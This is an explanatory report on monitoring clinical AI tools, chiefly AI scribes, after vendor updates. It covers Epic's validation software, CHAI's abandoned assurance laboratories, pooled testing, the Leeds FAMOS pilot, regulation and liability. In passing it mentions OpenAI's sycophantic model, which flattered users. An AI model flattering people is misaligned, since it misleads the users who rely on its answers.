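*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, arguing that customers can't easily identify flaws in opaque systems. The vendor has both versions of the product and knows what it changed. It can run 500 stored cases before any customer gets the update, and one such test serves every customer.

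Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, mostly at Google, propose that developers track drift and system stability, while hospitals evaluate whether a tool is safe in their clinical workflow. Each side would then do the checks it has the data for. But it is unclear who would count the symptoms missing from a scribe's notes, because the vendor's instructions could cause the omissions, while only someone with access to the visit can detect them.

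The main difficulty with vendors checking their own updates is that they have a commercial interest in finding them safe. A vendor may also be honestly mistaken, as OpenAI was about its sycophantic model, or may not know that the model's developer has changed something.

Disclosure would help, but companies resist parts of it. Anderson says in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* that CHAI asks for high-level descriptions of training data and methods in its model cards, so that companies needn't reveal their intellectual property. To judge an update, a hospital mostly needs the test results for the old and new versions, broken down by type of case. Sharing those results would reveal much less about how a company built its model than listing its training data would, although it might embarrass the company more.

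### Epic's software for checking AI

During the Biden administration, Epic announced software that would let hospitals test AI models on their own patients and monitor them afterwards. It collects and maps the data automatically, which Seth Hain of Epic described to Fierce Healthcare as the most time-consuming part of validation. Its dashboards update automatically and show results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Epic also planned to publish the monitoring template and data format so hospitals could monitor their own models and other companies' tools the same way. This could allow hospitals without data scientists to do some monitoring when they would otherwise do none.

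But Epic sells many of the tools that the software would check, which can cause trouble even if everyone there is honest. A dashboard that used Epic's original definition of sepsis might well have reassured Michigan Medicine about the first sepsis model, even though the dashboard would have been using data from Michigan's own patients. And if one company updates the product and the dashboard together, a change in what the dashboard counts as an error could hide a regression or falsely show one.

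A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding for itself what counts as an error and checking a small sample by hand. If clinicians find eight serious omissions in 100 notes and the dashboard shows one, the hospital shouldn't rely on the dashboard until someone explains the gap. A published template makes such gaps easier to explain because outsiders can see what the software measures. According to Epic's announcement, the software shows information about a model alongside local outcomes, which suits a sepsis score much better than a visit note.

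### The laboratories that CHAI planned

In late 2023, before CHAI wrote playbooks for hospitals, its leaders proposed a more ambitious plan for a national network of assurance laboratories. These independent testers would measure AI products against defined standards, so one good test could replace hundreds of poor ones. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the sites. In *Our goal*, CHAI promised a way to validate models that hospitals with few resources could use too.

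The plan collapsed in early 2025. Fierce Healthcare reported that when about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met to discuss it in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be and who would pay. Anderson now considers the idea a mistake. CHAI had assumed that clinicians most wanted help before buying a tool, but found that they were more interested in monitoring the tools already in use.

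CHAI turned instead to vetting companies that sell testing or governance services. One of them, BeeKeeperAI, tests different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on patient data from the Mount Sinai and Morehouse medical schools, but it can't provide local validation for a health system (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*). Under the terms in CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the model's developer approves the parameters of the performance report and publishing the results is optional, so a developer could keep a bad result private. In February 2026 one of the vetted companies said that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had told its partners to stop calling themselves certified.

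The laboratories also lost political support. Biden's health officials had promoted them, but in October 2025 two senior Trump administration officials accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They also refused to spend taxpayers' money on assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, then left CHAI.

Even a well-funded laboratory would have had trouble with updates, because its certificate would cover only the version it had tested. To keep certification current, vendors would have had to submit every new version and wait for the result before releasing it.

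### What pooling could still do

Sharing the work would greatly reduce how much each hospital has to check. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 5.3% to 8% requires reviewing 2,600 notes. If 200 hospitals using the same AI scribe divided these equally, each would review 13, which would take a little over two hours. The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and they could still miss a fault that affected only cardiology notes at ten of them.

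Shared tools might also save effort. NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, ran pilots of AI assurance for its own investigators and said the investigators were spending significant time on costly, duplicated or poorly tailored resources. Those were research projects, but hospitals have a similar problem when each writes its own rating forms and test cases.

Clinical laboratories may offer a better model than CHAI's original plan. For many blood tests, an outside body regularly sends US laboratories samples whose values it knows, and the staff run them as they would a patient's. A shared body could similarly send each hospital 20 recorded visits a month to play to its live scribe, then grade the resulting notes. At 15 minutes a visit, this would take each hospital five hours a month.

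The pattern of failures would also help trace the cause. If one hospital's notes left out the patient's chest tightness, its microphone or template would be the likely reason. If notes from 60 of 200 hospitals left it out in the month after an update, the update would be the likely cause. The body would have to replace the recordings often so that vendors couldn't adjust their products to them.

### The pilot at Leeds

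Leeds Teaching Hospitals, in England, has tried FAMOS, a monitoring system from Newton's Tree, which is separate from the companies whose tools it monitors. FAMOS tracks the data that go into an AI tool, the tool's outputs and how staff use them, according to *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*. *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* describes a pilot with imaging tools, in which a dashboard showed FAMOS's measures within 20 seconds of each output. Radiologists helped design the dashboard and regularly compared their own interpretations with the AI's. The pilot found patterns in image-quality problems and, at one site, clinicians who accepted the AI's outputs without enough scrutiny.

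This account gives no figures for either finding, and its writer, Haris Shuaib, is chief executive of Newton's Tree. *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives the second finding some outside support. The MHRA worked with the company and concluded that continuous monitoring could detect over-reliance caused by fatigue and time pressure. Clinicians who over-rely on a tool and stop checking it won't notice when an update makes it worse.

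The approach would be harder to apply to a scribe. A radiologist can read the same scan independently, so FAMOS can compare the tool's reading with the radiologist's, but nobody normally writes a second note of a visit. A purchased scribe also sends its audio to the vendor's cloud, where a hospital's monitoring system has no access to what the model received. Monitoring also needs funding, and Shuaib asks how an NHS organisation that doesn't monitor data quality for anything else would suddenly find the money to do it for AI.

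### Monitoring required by law

A regulator can force a company to monitor its product and report what it finds, which no hospital or voluntary body can do. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) supports such a duty. In the agency's trial programme for AI devices, real-world performance was hard to reproduce in controlled tests, so the agency considers robust monitoring after sale critical. According to a blog post from the company iatroX, stricter UK rules have required makers of medical devices, including software, to monitor real-world performance continuously and report incidents since 16 June 2025. NHS England thinks a scribe that summarises is probably a medical device, so these rules may well cover it.

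US law covers fewer tools. The FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices, but many scribes and chat tools aren't devices. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. States could fill some of the gap, but Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that Colorado has cut back its broad AI law and left only minimal requirements for healthcare providers covered by the federal privacy law. Huang and colleagues instead want stronger oversight and targeted support for hospitals with few resources.

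Where such duties do apply, the manufacturer still does the monitoring, so the regulator learns only what the manufacturer looked for. The manufacturer often can't see what later happened to the patient. A narrower rule might work better for updates. It could require vendors to announce every change, rerun an agreed set of tests and give customers the results for each type of case. This would partly answer AdvaMed's objection about burdens, because vendors would have to do this work only when they changed a tool.

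### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Legal responsibility affects how much each party is willing to spend on checking. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case about a death after screening for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor with that protection has less to lose in court from an update that omits symptoms. Medical Economics (2025) quotes a view that physicians "bear the biggest risk", and adds that hospitals are at risk if they fail to validate and audit their tools. Contracts can shift these risks in advance.

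The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to change this. In its October 2026 brief on each party's duties, it argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control, Vaidya reports. The AMA also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A vendor has less reason to test carefully if the hospital has agreed to cover its losses.

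In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA would hold a hospital, insurer or vendor responsible if it required the use of a particular product and this led to a harmful error.

The AMA represents the physicians it wants to protect, but its argument fits some tools well. In one of its examples, a tool makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. A chart summary that omits an allergy poses much the same problem. The argument is harder to apply to a scribe, because the doctor heard the patient mention her chest. Using a scribe as intended presumably includes reading the draft, so a court would still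 have to decide how carefully the doctor should have read it.

Moving liability to vendors would give them more reason to test changes before releasing them, though it would probably also raise prices. If hospitals were responsible only for tools they require staff to use, a hospital could avoid responsibility by making its scribe optional on paper, even though it chose and configured the product.

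Testing carries a legal risk. If a hospital finds serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts and keeps using the scribe, a patient's lawyer could use those results against it. Not testing is also risky, because a lawyer could accuse the hospital of failing to vet the tool. Legislators could encourage testing by letting hospitals use a record of regular tests and prompt action in their defence.

A patient harmed by an omission may also have to prove where the fault lay. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that accountability depends partly on how to prove fault inside an opaque model, and on what to do when damage appears only after deployment. The note carries only the doctor's name, and if it doesn't record which version of the tool produced it, the patient may be unable to connect the omission with the update.
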